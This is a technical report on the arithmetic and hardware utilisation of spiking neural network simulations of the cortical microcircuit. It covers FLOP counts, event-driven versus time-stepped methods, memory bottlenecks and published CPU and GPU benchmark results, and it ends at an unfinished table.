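**Synaptic events.** The network fires 247,000 spikes per simulated second, and each one crosses 3,880 synapses, which makes about 960 million synaptic events. At one addition per event, that is about $10^9$ FLOPs per simulated second. Published simulations give similar rates. Senk and colleagues report about 2.47 million spikes and 9.6 billion synaptic events in ten simulated seconds, and Schöfmann and colleagues recorded 223 million spikes in 15 simulated minutes, which is also about 247,000 per second. *Simulation of networks of spiking neurons*, by Brette, Rudolph and colleagues, treats the number of events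 as the minimum, up to a constant factor, for any algorithm that accounts for every spike transmission. Running the network takes more operations than this, because the count leaves out the neurons' own updates.

**Neuron updates.** At 10,000 steps per second, 77,169 neurons need $7.7 \times 10^8$ updates. Each update of the voltage and input current takes three multiplications and three additions if the program computes the decay factors in advance. Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe (2026), in *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, allow 5 FLOPs for the simplest integrate-and-fire neuron and about 8 more if it has separate excitatory and inhibitory inputs that fade over time. At 10 FLOPs per update, a round figure between 6 and 13 that excludes generating the random external spikes, the neurons need about $7.7 \times 10^9$ FLOPs. Adding the synaptic events brings the total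 close to $10^{10}$. The neurons account for about eight times as much arithmetic as the synapses, even though there are 3,880 synapses for every neuron.

**Synapse updates.** The main emulation estimates of 2008 and 2025 both count one update per synapse at every step. A synapse receives 3.2 spikes in 10,000 steps, so only one update in 3,125 coincides with a spike. The total is $3 \times 10^{12}$ FLOPs at one FLOP per update, or $3 \times 10^{13}$ at the ten FLOPs per update that the 2008 roadmap specifies.

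The full matrix has a row and a column for every neuron, for a total of 6 billion entries. About 5% of them correspond to a synapse, and the rest are zero. At each step, the program multiplies every entry by one if the sending neuron has just fired and by zero if it hasn't, then adds up the products. This takes two FLOPs per entry.

The number of events does not depend on the time step. A step of 1 millisecond would require a tenth as many neuron updates, synapse updates and matrix products, but it could change the results. In a network of 225 neurons that Brette and colleagues tested, rounding spike times to the nearest step could delay, cancel or create moments when most of the neurons fired together.

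### Time-stepped and event-driven algorithms

Unlike an event-driven algorithm, a time-stepped one updates every element at every tick of a simulated clock, whether or not a spike has arrived. (Brette and colleagues call it "clock-driven".) The total of $8.7 \times 10^9$ FLOPs assumes a mixture, with time-stepped neurons and event-driven synapses. The cost of such a program per biological second is

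$$c_U \frac{N}{\Delta t} + c_P N K \nu$$

where $c_U$ is the cost of updating one neuron and $c_P$ the cost of delivering one event. The events dominate only if the number of spikes that a neuron receives per step, $K\nu\Delta t$, is much larger than $c_U/c_P$. A microcircuit neuron receives 1.24 spikes per step from the rest of the network, and an update takes about ten times as many FLOPs as an event.

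A program could make the neurons event-driven too, but in the microcircuit this would increase the number of updates. The program has to update a neuron whenever it receives a spike. A microcircuit neuron fires only about three times a second, but it receives 12,400 spikes in that time, which is more than the number of time steps.

Each update would also take more arithmetic. In a time-stepped program, all intervals are the same length, so the decay factors never change. With irregular intervals, the program must compute two new exponentials per update, one for the voltage and one for the current. Bossard and colleagues count an exponential as 10 FLOPs, so the exponentials alone would take $1.9 \times 10^{10}$ FLOPs per biological second, about twice the total for the mixed program. The program would also have to predict when each neuron will next fire, revise the prediction after every new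 input, and keep the predictions in a sorted queue. Event-driven neurons save work when inputs are rare and avoid rounding spike times to the clock, but they would probably increase the operation count for the microcircuit.

### Why the spikes can be the same

The full matrix gives the same input to each neuron as a list of events, because the extra products are all zero. Updating every synapse separately is redundant for a different reason. Suppose that each synapse $i$ onto a neuron has its own current $I_i$, and that every current shrinks by the same factor $\rho$ at each step. Then

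$$\sum_i \rho I_i = \rho \sum_i I_i$$

so the program can store only the sum, multiply it once per step and add a weight to it when a spike arrives. For a microcircuit neuron, one multiplication replaces 3,880.

Brette and colleagues explain that this works for synapses that have the same linear dynamics, as long as the effect of a spike doesn't depend on the synapse's current state. It fails for synapses that saturate, and for those with NMDA receptors, whose response depends on the voltage of the receiving neuron. A model with such synapses may need a separate variable for each, and then some of the $3 \times 10^{12}$ updates are necessary.

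Even the microcircuit is guaranteed to produce the same spikes only if the arithmetic is exact. Adding numbers in a different order changes the rounding, and the resulting tiny change in voltage can shift a spike. The benchmark requires only that a simulation match reference statistics, such as firing rates, correlations and the intervals between spikes.

The count can be smaller still if only statistics matter. Senk and colleagues note that a mean-field theory, which describes the activity of whole populations rather than single neurons, reproduces the averages and correlations of the microcircuit's population activity. By a formula that Bossard and colleagues give for one such model, eight populations would take about $1.7 \times 10^7$ FLOPs per biological second, some 500 times fewer than the spiking simulation. Because it has no individual neurons, a mean-field model is not a neuron-level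 emulation and is closer to a functional anchor.

### Running the sparse network as a dense one

Accelerators compute matrix products efficiently, which is a reason to run the network as a dense one despite the wasted operations. In the microcircuit, this multiplies the synaptic arithmetic by about $10^5$. The dense version has 20 matrix entries for every synapse, 3,125 steps for every spike, and two FLOPs per entry instead of one per event, for a combined factor of about 124,000.

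At its 16-bit peak, a Rubin GPU could do the $1.2 \times 10^{14}$ FLOPs for one biological second in 0.03 seconds. Reading memory would take much longer. In 16-bit numbers the matrix occupies 11.9 gigabytes, far more than a GPU's caches hold, so the program has to read it from main memory at every step. Each biological second requires reading $1.2 \times 10^{14}$ bytes, which takes 6.2 seconds at full bandwidth. The simulation would run six times slower than biology and use about half a percent of the chip's peak FLOP rate, even counting multiplications by zero as useful work.

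A dense layer can come closer to the hardware's peak throughput by processing many inputs in one batch. A single run of a spiking network cannot batch its time steps this way, because the shortest delays are one step long, so spikes in one step can affect the next. Batching hundreds of runs of the same wiring, each with different random input, would come much closer to the peak, but no single run would finish sooner.

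Schöfmann and colleagues store each synapse in 7 bytes, including its weight, delay and target. At that size, an event-driven program reads 6.7 gigabytes of synapse data for the events in one biological second, about 18,000 times less than the dense program.

The total of $1.2 \times 10^{14}$ FLOPs is also a minimum for the dense method, because one matrix product per step gives every synapse the same delay. Schöfmann and colleagues allow for delays of up to 60 steps in the microcircuit. Using a separate full matrix for each possible delay would raise the total to $7 \times 10^{15}$ FLOPs.

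Date, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SuperNeuroMAT*, present a simulator that works entirely with matrices and vectors. At each step it computes all the voltages $\mathbf{v}$ together:

$$\mathbf{v}[t] = \mathbf{v}[t-1] - \boldsymbol{\lambda} + \mathbf{x}[t] + W^{T}\mathbf{s}[t-1]$$

$\boldsymbol{\lambda}$ is a constant leak, $\mathbf{x}$ is the external input, $W$ is the weight matrix, and $\mathbf{s}$ is a list of ones and zeros showing which neurons fired at the previous step. SuperNeuroMAT implements a delay of several steps by inserting a chain of extra neurons that pass the spike along one step at a time. Doing this for every synapse in the microcircuit would add billions of neurons.

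SuperNeuroMAT has a dense mode, which stores the whole matrix, and a sparse mode, which stores only the synapses that exist. Date and colleagues compared them on random networks, with 100 time steps per run and ten runs for each configuration. These are the average run times for 10,000 neurons:

| Share of possible connections present | Dense mode (seconds) | Sparse mode (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
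| 0.01% | 179 | 3.93 |
| 0.1% | 176 | 6.67 |
| 1% | 184 | 23.0 |
| 10% | 273 | 200 |
| 100% | 508 | 2,140 |

Sparse mode was 8 times as fast as dense mode at 1% density and 1.4 times as fast at 10%. The microcircuit's density is 5%, which lies between the two. On networks of 10 or 100 neurons, dense mode was faster at every density.

These ratios are far below $10^5$, partly because the sparse mode is not event-driven and updates every synapse at each step, whether or not it carries a spike. The other mode updates every matrix entry, so at a density of 10% the two update counts differ only by a factor of ten. Sparse mode also has to look up where each weight belongs. On the fully connected network, where both modes handle the same number of weights, sparse mode took four times as long.

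The run times also include building the network and running a learning rule, which takes work proportional to $N^2$ in both modes. In a separate comparison with other simulators on the same machine, dense mode ran a fully connected network of 10,000 neurons in 7.18 seconds, so the matrix product probably accounts for little of the 508 seconds in the table. The test is good evidence that sparse storage is faster for large, sparsely connected networks, but it doesn't reliably show how much time spike delivery alone would save.

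Dense execution becomes less attractive as networks grow, because the number of possible connections rises with the square of the number of neurons. For a human brain with 86 billion neurons and $10^{15}$ synapses, only about one matrix entry in seven million would correspond to a synapse.

### When event-driven savings shrink

The ratio of synapse updates to synaptic events is $1/(\nu\Delta t)$, so it falls as neurons fire faster. At 100 spikes per second, a rate used in several older brain estimates, the ratio would be 100 instead of 3,125. With a time step of 1 millisecond as well, it would be 10. If handling an event then took ten times as long as a regular update, processing only the events would save no time. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that in large, densely connected networks with high spike rates, the overhead of managing events might cancel the benefit.

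Savings also shrink when each neuron requires more arithmetic. Between inputs, the state of an integrate-and-fire neuron follows a known formula, so a program can directly compute its state at any later time. The Hodgkin-Huxley model has no such formula. Its ion channels open and close continuously in response to the voltage, which they also change, so a program has to update the neuron's state in small time steps even when no spike arrives.

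If the microcircuit had Hodgkin-Huxley neurons and produced the same spikes, the neurons would need $9.3 \times 10^{10}$ FLOPs per biological second at Izhikevich's figure of 120 FLOPs per step, about a hundred times as many as the synaptic events. Assuming one FLOP per synapse update and one per event, switching from time-stepped to event-driven synapses reduces the total about 350-fold with integrate-and-fire neurons and 33-fold with Hodgkin-Huxley neurons.

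Counting only events can therefore greatly underestimate the computation needed. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) estimates that a fruit fly's brain needs $10^9$ FLOP/s, based on 1,000 synapses per neuron and 10 spikes per second. At one FLOP per event, that implies 100,000 neurons. The paper acknowledges that this ignores computation inside neurons. At Izhikevich's figure, 100,000 Hodgkin-Huxley neurons would need $1.2 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP/s, or 120 times the estimate.

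Zanichelli and colleagues nevertheless report that event-driven synapses cut their totals by several orders of magnitude for every species they considered, even in their more complex model, where the Hodgkin-Huxley neurons remain time-stepped. For a human brain, this is hard to reconcile with their rounded figure of $10^{19}$ FLOP/s. The Hodgkin-Huxley neurons alone account for about a twentieth of that, so the total would fall only about 20-fold even if the synapses took no arithmetic. The limit rises to about 80-fold if each compartment takes 300 FLOPs per millisecond, near the low end of their range, instead of 1,200. A larger cut is possible only if the time-stepped total for the complex model is well above $10^{19}$. The total for their simple model could fall by a larger factor, because its integrate-and-fire neurons need far less arithmetic.

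## Why does spiking simulation leave arithmetic units idle?

A spiking network simulator spends most of its time finding data, moving data and waiting. Schöfmann and colleagues divide each simulation cycle into four phases, called update, collocate, communicate and deliver. A cycle can cover as much biological time as the shortest synaptic delay in the network, because no spike affects another neuron sooner than that. In the cortical microcircuit, that delay is a single 0.1-millisecond step, so the program runs all four phases 10,000 times per biological second.

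### One spike, four phases

In the update phase, each core (one of the chip's processors) advances the voltages of its neurons by one step. When a neuron crosses its threshold, the core resets that neuron's voltage and records its number. In the collocate phase, the cores gather the numbers of all the neurons that have just fired into compact lists, each with its length at the front. In the communicate phase, they send the lists to the cores that hold those neurons' synapses. The lists are short because only about 25 of the microcircuit's neurons fire in an average step.

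In the deliver phase, a receiving core looks up number 500 in a table and finds two positions in memory, where that neuron's synapses begin and end. Each synapse between them has a weight, a delay and a target. The core can't add the weight to the target's input right away, because the delay has not yet passed. It adds the weight to a ring buffer, a row of slots that the program keeps for each neuron, with one slot for each time step up to the longest delay. The position of the slot is

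$$(t_{\text{now}} + d) \bmod d_{\text{max}}$$

where $t_{\text{now}}$ is the current position in the buffer, $d$ the delay in steps and $d_{\text{max}}$ the number of slots. With 60 slots, a current position of 50 and a delay of 15 steps, the weight goes into slot 5, because the count starts again from zero after slot 59. Fifteen steps later, the update phase reads the total in slot 5, adds it to the neuron's input current and clears the slot for reuse.

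Schöfmann and colleagues used Graphcore accelerators, which have memory beside each core. On this hardware, neuron updates take the least time of any phase, although they make up nearly nine-tenths of the roughly $10^{10}$ FLOPs in the event-driven count for the microcircuit. Delivery takes the most time, and the collocate and communicate phases each take longer than the updates despite needing no floating-point operations.

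### Too few operations per byte

Spike delivery performs one addition per synapse, for which Schöfmann and colleagues store 7 bytes. Its arithmetic intensity is therefore at most one-seventh of a FLOP per byte, far below the 6.8 FLOPs per byte that a Rubin GPU needs to reach its 32-bit peak.

The ring buffer can make this much worse. Adding to a 4-byte slot means reading the slot and writing it back, which moves another 8 bytes. Processors also fetch data from main memory in whole cache lines, which are 64 bytes on Intel's server chips, and later write the whole line back. If the next weight belongs to a neuron elsewhere in memory, the other 60 bytes go unused. The table gives the intensity in each case and the share of peak that the roofline allows, calculated for a Rubin with 19.2 trillion bytes per second of bandwidth and, for simplicity, the same 64-byte lines.

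| Data moved to or from main memory per synaptic event | Bytes | FLOPs per byte | Highest possible share of 32-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapse only | 7 | 0.14 | 2.1% |
| Synapse, and a slot read and written | 15 | 0.067 | 1.0% |
| Synapse, and a whole cache line read and written | 135 | 0.0074 | 0.11% |

The row that applies depends on the size of the network. The microcircuit's ring buffers take up about 19 megabytes, which may fit in a large cache, so the first row is a fair approximation if they stay there. Its synapses take up 2.1 gigabytes and have to be read from main memory. In a network with a hundred times as many neurons, the ring buffers would take up nearly 2 gigabytes, and the last row would be more accurate.

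The program also can't read a weight once and use it several times, because it typically doesn't use that weight again until the same neuron next fires, about 3,000 steps later.

### Scattered addresses

A program with low arithmetic intensity can still use all of the memory's bandwidth, but many simulations can't use it all productively because the data they need is scattered across memory.

Cremonesi, Hager and colleagues (2019), in *Analytic Performance Modeling and Analysis of Detailed Neuron Simulations*, measured the cost of scattering by itself. On an 18-core Intel Skylake processor, they delivered spikes to synapses in the order in which the synapses lay in memory, and then in random order. With 16 threads running in parallel, an event took 7.9 clock cycles in memory order and 58.8 in random order. The arithmetic was the same both times. By their estimate, though, each event moved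 220 bytes in memory order and 1,740 in random order, where almost every value brought in a cache line of its own. (These synapses have many more variables than the microcircuit's.)

A modern processor reduces the slowdown by requesting the data for one spike while it is still handling another. Cremonesi and colleagues found that multiplying the number of memory accesses by the full delay of one access overestimates the running time by more than a factor of ten.

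Pronold, Jordan and colleagues (2021), in *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck*, studied the same problem in NEST, a widely used simulator for ordinary processors. They increased the network size along with the number of processes (separately running copies of the program), so each process always had 125,000 neurons and about the same amount of arithmetic. But spike delivery took 3.9 times as long with 512 processes as with 2.

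NEST stores the synapses from one neuron next to each other in memory, so a core can read them in one continuous run. When more cores share the network, each core holds fewer of a neuron's targets. If a neuron has 10,000 targets and each process has 12 threads, the average run falls from about 400 synapses with 2 processes to fewer than two with 512. The program then has to jump to a new place in memory for nearly every synapse, as well as for every ring buffer.

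Pronold and colleagues reorganized the code to reduce the waiting. One version collects 16 synapses and starts fetching all 16 ring buffers before adding the weights. Another finds the start and length of 16 runs of synapses, then processes them. Together with an earlier restructuring of the code, these changes cut delivery time by a factor of 2.1 with 2 processes and 2.9 with 1,024. The whole simulation took 43% less time with few processes and 49% less with 512. With 1,024, the reduction was only 28%, because communication between the machines had begun to dominate.

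These changes nearly doubled the simulation's utilization without changing its FLOP count, so a utilization figure depends as much on the implementation as on the algorithm.

The gains also depended on the processor. On a newer machine, fetching the ring buffers early made no difference or slowed the program down, perhaps because the hardware was already fetching the data in time. Handling the runs in batches still saved up to 20%.

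Scattered addresses also keep a program from using vector units, which apply one instruction to several numbers at once. A Skylake core reaches its peak only when both of its vector units multiply and add 8 numbers each in every cycle. At 2.3 billion cycles per second, that is 73.6 billion FLOP/s per core. A program that only adds, one number at a time, can reach at most a sixteenth of this, even if all its data are already in the core.

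Spike delivery is close to that case. The weights may be adjacent in memory, but each must be added to the value at an address that depends on its target and delay, and two weights in the same group may need the same address. Schöfmann and colleagues could not vectorize the additions on their accelerator, and storing the weights in 16 bits saved memory but no time. GPUs have a similar problem with their fastest circuits, the matrix units. Aizaz and colleagues point out that GPUs typically handle low-precision weights in these units, which don't support the operations that spiking networks need. The Rubin's 16-bit peak is therefore largely irrelevant to spiking simulation.

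Regular arithmetic is so much faster than scattered arithmetic that doing more of it can save time. In the fastest configuration that Schöfmann and colleagues tried, 16 cores each keep their own copy of the ring buffers for a group of neurons, so they can deliver spikes without interfering with one another. At every step, the program adds the 16 copies together. For the whole microcircuit, this takes about 1.2 million additions per step, 12 times the number of synaptic events (96,000). But the additions are in a fixed order, so the vector units can do them.

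### Waiting for the slowest thread

All cores must finish a phase before the program can safely start the next, so each phase takes as long as its slowest thread. On a parallel machine with few neurons per core, the threads' running times can differ widely.

Schöfmann and colleagues ran the microcircuit on 35,328 threads. An average step has 96,000 events, or only 2.7 per thread. Some threads get none, and in a simulated assignment of spikes to threads, the busiest thread got 18.3 on average. If delivery time is proportional to the number of events, the average thread works about 15% of the time and spends the rest waiting for the busiest one.

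Spreading each neuron's synapses over all the threads would reduce the largest load from 18.3 events to 11.8, but the busiest thread would have to look up about 10 spikes per step instead of 4. Schöfmann and colleagues also spread each population of neurons evenly over the groups of cores, so that a very active population would not overload a few of them. This allowed smaller buffers but did not remove the extreme loads, because a thread could still happen to receive several spikes in the same step.

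The load is uneven mainly because a small job is split among so many threads. If each thread had 270 events per step instead of 2.7, and the spikes arrived independently, the busiest of 35,328 threads would have only about 25% more events than the average. Real neurons sometimes fire together, which would make the loads less even than this estimate. Utilization would still improve, but the simulation would run more slowly.

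Cremonesi and Schürmann (2019) warn in *Telling neuronal apples from oranges* that GPUs are especially prone to load imbalance because they have so many cores. Irregular firing causes this imbalance in simple models. In detailed models, differences in neuron shape can cause it even when no neurons fire.

### Fixed delays in every step

Some delays don't depend on how much work there is in a step. A GPU runs a program as a series of kernels, small routines that the host computer launches one after another. Simulators typically launch several per time step so that all cores finish one phase before any starts the next. Senk and colleagues cite a minimum of 2.5 microseconds per launch, measured on an NVIDIA DGX-1, and note that the GPU simulator GeNN launches four kernels per step for the microcircuit. Launches therefore take at least 10 microseconds per step, and each step simulates 100 microseconds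 of biological time. However fast the GPU is, the real-time factor (running time divided by biological time simulated) can't fall below around 0.1, which is ten times faster than biology.

One step of the microcircuit takes about 870,000 FLOPs in the event-driven count, which a Rubin could do in 7 nanoseconds at its 32-bit peak. If each step also had 10 microseconds of launch delays, utilization could not exceed 0.07%, even with instant memory access and perfectly balanced loads. The 10-microsecond figure comes from an older machine, and a program with fewer kernels would have shorter delays, but even a tenfold reduction would raise the limit only to 0.7%.

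When a neural network is spread over several computers, the cable between them adds a delay. Senk and colleagues give the latency of InfiniBand, a fast network for supercomputers, as 5 microseconds for an older version and 0.5 for a modern one. Neuroscientists would like to run the microcircuit 100 times faster than biology, which leaves 1 microsecond per step. A single message would take five times that long on the older version and half that long on the modern one.

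An exchange among many processes can take much longer than one message. Cremonesi and Schürmann modeled a common method in which the processes stand in a ring and pass the data around it. If the messages are small, an exchange among $P$ processes takes about

$$(P-1) \times 1.8 \ \text{microseconds}.$$

For 32 processes, that is 56 microseconds, more than half the time available for a 100-microsecond step in a real-time simulation. Other methods of exchange can be faster. Cremonesi and Schürmann found that latency always became the main limit on large clusters, and that network bandwidth never was in any configuration they considered.

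Longer synaptic delays reduce both problems. In the networks that Pronold and colleagues simulated, every delay is 1.5 milliseconds, so the processes need to exchange spikes only once every 15 time steps. A simulator can also take one neuron through all 15 steps while its data are still in the cache, then move to the next. Neither is possible in the microcircuit, where the shortest delay is a single step. The two kinds of network could therefore have the same FLOP count but leave arithmetic units idle for very different fractions of the time.

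### Do detailed neurons waste less?

Neurons more detailed than the simple ones discussed so far take much more arithmetic, so they might make better use of the chip.

Cremonesi and Schürmann compared three published models on the Skylake processor. The Brunel model has integrate-and-fire neurons and current-based synapses, in which a spike adds a current that doesn't depend on the receiving neuron's voltage. The Simplified model also treats each neuron as a single point, but its synapses are conductance-based. Their current does depend on the voltage, so the program has to recompute it at every step. The Reconstructed model has branched neurons with ion channels and individual conductance-based synapses. Cremonesi and Schürmann predicted how long each part of the program would take from the speed of the arithmetic and of every link between the core, its caches and main memory, much like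 a roofline with more levels. For most parts, their single-core predictions were within 20 to 30% of the measured times.

| Model | Data moved per neuron per biological millisecond (kilobytes) | Neurons that one chip could simulate in real time | Speedup if all data were in the fastest cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brunel | 8 | 39,000 | 34 |
| Simplified | 130 | 790 | 6.6 |
| Reconstructed | 59,000 | 4 | 2.4 |

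The last column is the most relevant to idle arithmetic units, though it is hypothetical because even one Reconstructed neuron is too big for that cache. With instant access to its data, the Brunel model would run 34 times faster, so it must spend nearly all its time waiting for data. The Reconstructed model would run only 2.4 times faster, because arithmetic would soon become the limit.

The type of synapse affected how quickly a model saturated memory bandwidth more than the amount of branching did. Both models with conductance-based synapses saturated it with fewer cores than the Brunel model. Even when the program reuses cached data where it can, memory bandwidth accounts for all of the Simplified model's running time and about 60% of the Reconstructed model's. Delivering spikes takes more than 60% of the Brunel model's running time when the data come from main memory, but Cremonesi and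 colleagues found that it rarely takes more than 10% in detailed simulations.

The cycle times measured in the two studies allow an estimate of how much of the Skylake's peak each kind of work uses. The FLOP counts below are rough, based on the equations and published code, and treat each exponential as 10 FLOPs, as Bossard and colleagues do. The times are for the whole chip, with data from main memory, and the peak is 1,325 billion FLOP/s with 64-bit numbers.

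| Work | FLOPs | Clock cycles | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver a spike through a simple synapse | 1 | 2.8 | 0.06% |
| Update an integrate-and-fire neuron | 10 to 20 | 6.2 | 0.3 to 0.6% |
| Compute the current through one type of ion channel | 6 | 3.8 | 0.3% |
| Compute the current through a detailed excitatory synapse | 30 | 4.4 | 1.2% |
| Update the state of an ion channel | 50 | 2.0 | 4.3% |

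The first row fits the estimate for whole cache lines. The Skylake's memory can move about 128 bytes in 2.8 cycles, enough to read one line and write one line.

The state of an ion channel is the fraction of its gates that are open. Updating it takes three exponentials and several divisions on about 88 bytes of data, or around 0.6 FLOPs per byte. Arithmetic limits the speed of this update on one core, but memory bandwidth limits it when all 18 cores are running. Computing the current through a channel takes only a few additions and multiplications on about 130 bytes, so it becomes memory-bound with far fewer cores running.

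In the detailed Reconstructed model, computing currents takes almost 60% of the time and updating states takes nearly 40%. Weighted by time, the figures in the table suggest a utilization of about 2% for the Reconstructed model and 0.2% for the Brunel model. An operation in the Reconstructed model would therefore need roughly a tenth as much hardware as one in the Brunel model. This estimate depends on how one counts exponentials. If each counts as one FLOP, the share of peak for updating an ion channel would fall from 4.3% to about 2%. The estimate also covers only two models on one processor and leaves out the parts of the program that manage queues of spikes.

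Detailed neurons should have a similar advantage on an accelerator. Under the roofline model, a Rubin could update ion channels at up to about 17% of its 32-bit peak, compared with 2% for delivering spikes in the most favorable case. Fixed delays also take up a smaller share of each step because the detailed model has more work to do, and its speed hardly depends on how often the neurons fire. But it gets no benefit from matrix units, and a higher peak helps it only to the extent that memory bandwidth rises too. Cremonesi and colleagues compared the Skylake with an Intel chip about five years older. The Skylake had 7.5 times the peak FLOP/s and 2.6 times the memory bandwidth, and it ran the detailed simulation about 3 times faster. They expected an accelerator with 1 trillion bytes per second of bandwidth to outperform the Skylake by a factor of 9 to 10, which is the ratio of the two bandwidths.

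The detailed model uses the chip better, but it still runs 10,000 times slower per neuron than the Brunel model. No single multiplier for idle hardware fits every emulation estimate. The spike-triggered additions in Carlsmith's low-end synapse term use the arithmetic units about as poorly as anything in the table. The time-stepped synapse updates that dominate the 2025 emulation estimate would more easily keep the units busy, because a program can make them in whatever order suits the memory.

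## How much of a chip's peak do spiking simulations use?

Published CPU and GPU simulations of the cortical microcircuit model use about 0.03% to 0.3% of their hardware's peak FLOP/s. Developers of spiking simulators publish speed and energy use rather than FLOP/s, so this report's percentages are calculated from the published speeds and the event-driven count of roughly $10^{10}$ FLOPs per biological second.

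### What counts as a valid run

A simulator could be fast because it gets the spikes wrong. Senk and colleagues therefore recommend an accuracy test, separate from the speed test. The simulator runs 15 minutes of biological time, and the researchers compute three distributions:

- the firing rates of individual neurons
- the irregularity of each neuron's firing, which is the standard deviation of the intervals between its spikes divided by their mean (0 for a perfectly regular neuron, about 1 for a random one)
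- the correlations between the spike counts of pairs of neurons in short time bins

At a minimum, these distributions must visibly overlap with those from a trusted simulator. To calculate the correlations, Schöfmann and colleagues sampled 200 neurons from each population and counted their spikes in 2-millisecond bins.

The test can't detect every shortcut. Senk and colleagues cite a study in which the correlations stayed the same when every synaptic weight took the mean of its distribution. A simulator could therefore store a handful of weights instead of 300 million, read far less memory and still pass. They trust developers to represent each synapse individually, and ask those who can't to say so.

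The recommended speed test simulates at least 10 seconds of biological time with spike recording switched off, and averages the results over ten random seeds. Timing starts after the program has built the network and the activity has settled. Developers can represent input from the rest of the brain as a constant current (DC drive), which takes almost no computation, or as random spikes (Poisson drive), which require a random number generator. Both give accurate activity statistics, but their speeds can differ.

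Energy use has its own measure, the energy per synaptic event:

$$E_{\text{syn}} = \frac{\int_0^{T_{\text{wall}}} P(t)\,dt}{N K \nu \, T_{\text{model}}}$$

$P$ is the power the whole system draws at the wall socket, $T_{\text{wall}}$ is the running time, and $T_{\text{model}}$ is the biological time simulated. The denominator is the number of synaptic events, about 960 million per biological second on any machine. The name is slightly misleading because the numerator also includes the energy used to update neurons and keep idle components switched on. The numerator excludes the energy used to cool the room.

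### Speeds from 2018 to 2023

The table gives results that Senk and colleagues collected, plus one for the Jetson TX2, a small GPU module for robots and other devices. A node is one computer in a cluster, and NEST GPU is a version of NEST for graphics processors.

| Hardware | Simulator | Real-time factor | Energy per synaptic event (microjoules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 nodes, each with 2 Intel Xeon E5-2680 v3 | NEST | 2.47 | 9.9 |
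| 3 nodes, each with 2 Intel Xeon E5-2680 v3 | NEST | 4.58 | 5.8 |
| 1 node with 2 AMD EPYC 7702 | NEST | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2 nodes, each with 2 AMD EPYC 7702 | NEST | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| NVIDIA Jetson TX2 | GeNN | 26.1 | 0.30 |
| NVIDIA V100 | GeNN | 1.84 | 0.47 |
| NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti | NEST GPU | 1.06 | 0.25 |
| NVIDIA Titan RTX | GeNN | 0.70 | – |
| NVIDIA RTX 4090 | NEST GPU | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| NVIDIA RTX 4090 | GeNN | 0.27 | 0.074 |

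The Xeon, Jetson and V100 results date from 2018, when no CPU or GPU could run the model in real time. In *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density*, Kurth, Senk and colleagues (2021) ran it faster than real time on a single computer with two AMD processors. (The paper's text gives slightly slower results than its table, with real-time factors of 0.70 for one node and 0.59 for two.) They used a newer version of NEST as well as newer hardware, and Senk and colleagues say that nobody knows how much each contributed to the improvement.

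The RTX 4090 results come from *Runtime Construction of Large-Scale Spiking Neuronal Network Models on GPU Devices* (2023). GeNN was faster than NEST GPU on the same card, even though the table lists GeNN's result with random input and NEST GPU's with constant current. At 0.074 microjoules per event, simulating one biological second takes about 71 joules. The brain uses an estimated 19 to 760 femtojoules per event, so the simulation uses roughly 100,000 to 4 million times as much.

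Some of the energy figures in the table are less certain than they look. The V100's is an estimate, because the researchers had no physical access to the machine. They measured a computer with an older GPU, subtracted that GPU's reported power and added the V100's. The Jetson used less energy per event than the V100, but it ran about 25 times slower than real time (*Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware*, 2019), which could make it useless for a robot.

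Results on newer GPUs are hard to find. A community table in *Performance benchmarking*, part of the documentation for the PD14 model (another name for the microcircuit), has no GPU newer than the RTX 4090, which went on sale in 2022. Schöfmann and colleagues list the 4090 as the fastest GPU in their 2026 comparison. Since 2022, NVIDIA has released two generations of data-center accelerators, Hopper and Blackwell, and announced Rubin.

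Senk and colleagues found that the real-time factor on CPUs and GPUs has fallen roughly with the square of the process node, a nominal measure of how small a manufacturer can make a chip's features. Halving that size fits about four times as many transistors in the same area, so simulation speed has grown about as fast as transistor density. Even so, they think conventional chips will struggle to reach a factor of 0.1 without better algorithms.

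More data on newer CPUs may soon be available. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), whose tests manufacturers use to compare processors, included NEST in its 2026 suite. According to SPEC's *867.nest_s*, the multithreaded test runs the microcircuit and one other network. Li, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *SPEC CPU2026*, counted about 300 published score reports for the suite in its first three months. However, the test gives one combined score for both networks, so the real-time factor for each can't be recovered from it. The test also checks only the total number of spikes, which is a much weaker check than comparing three distributions.

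### From speed to utilization

If a simulation takes $F$ useful FLOPs per biological second and runs at a real-time factor $q$ on hardware with peak $P$, its utilization is

$$U = \frac{F}{q \times P}.$$

For the event-driven microcircuit, $F$ is $8.7 \times 10^9$, assuming 10 FLOPs per neuron update and one per synaptic event. The peaks below come from each chip's number of arithmetic units and rated clock speed. For example, an EPYC 7702 has 64 cores that can each do 16 double-precision (64-bit) FLOPs per cycle at a base clock of 2 GHz, so its peak is 2.05 trillion FLOP/s. An RTX 4090 has 16,384 units that can each do one single-precision (32-bit) multiplication and one addition per cycle, at up to 2.52 GHz. The table uses 64-bit peaks for the CPUs, because NEST calculates in double precision, and 32-bit peaks for the GPUs.

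| Hardware and simulator | Peak (trillion FLOP/s) | Utilization | Peak × real-time factor (trillion FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 Xeon E5-2680 v3, NEST | 11.5 | 0.03% | 28 |
| 6 Xeon E5-2680 v3, NEST | 2.9 | 0.07% | 13 |
| 2 EPYC 7702, NEST | 4.1 | 0.32% | 2.7 |
| 4 EPYC 7702, NEST | 8.2 | 0.20% | 4.3 |
| Jetson TX2, GeNN | 0.67 | 0.05% | 17 |
| V100, GeNN | 15 | 0.03% | 28 |
| RTX 2080 Ti, NEST GPU | 13.4 | 0.06% | 14 |
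| Titan RTX, GeNN | 16.3 | 0.08% | 11 |
| RTX 4090, NEST GPU | 82.6 | 0.03% | 32 |
| RTX 4090, GeNN | 82.6 | 0.04% | 22 |

On the single EPYC node, each of the 128 cores simulates about 600 neurons and handles 750 synaptic events per time step, which takes fewer than 7,000 useful FLOPs. The step lasts 67 microseconds, or 134,000 clock cycles. Each core therefore does one useful FLOP every 20 cycles, although it could do 16 per cycle.

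The number of FLOPs per neuron update is the least certain input. The figure of 10 leaves out the work of generating random input, so 20 may be fairer for GeNN.

| FLOPs per neuron update | FLOPs per biological second | Utilization, 2 EPYC 7702 | Utilization, RTX 4090 with GeNN |
|---|---|---|---|
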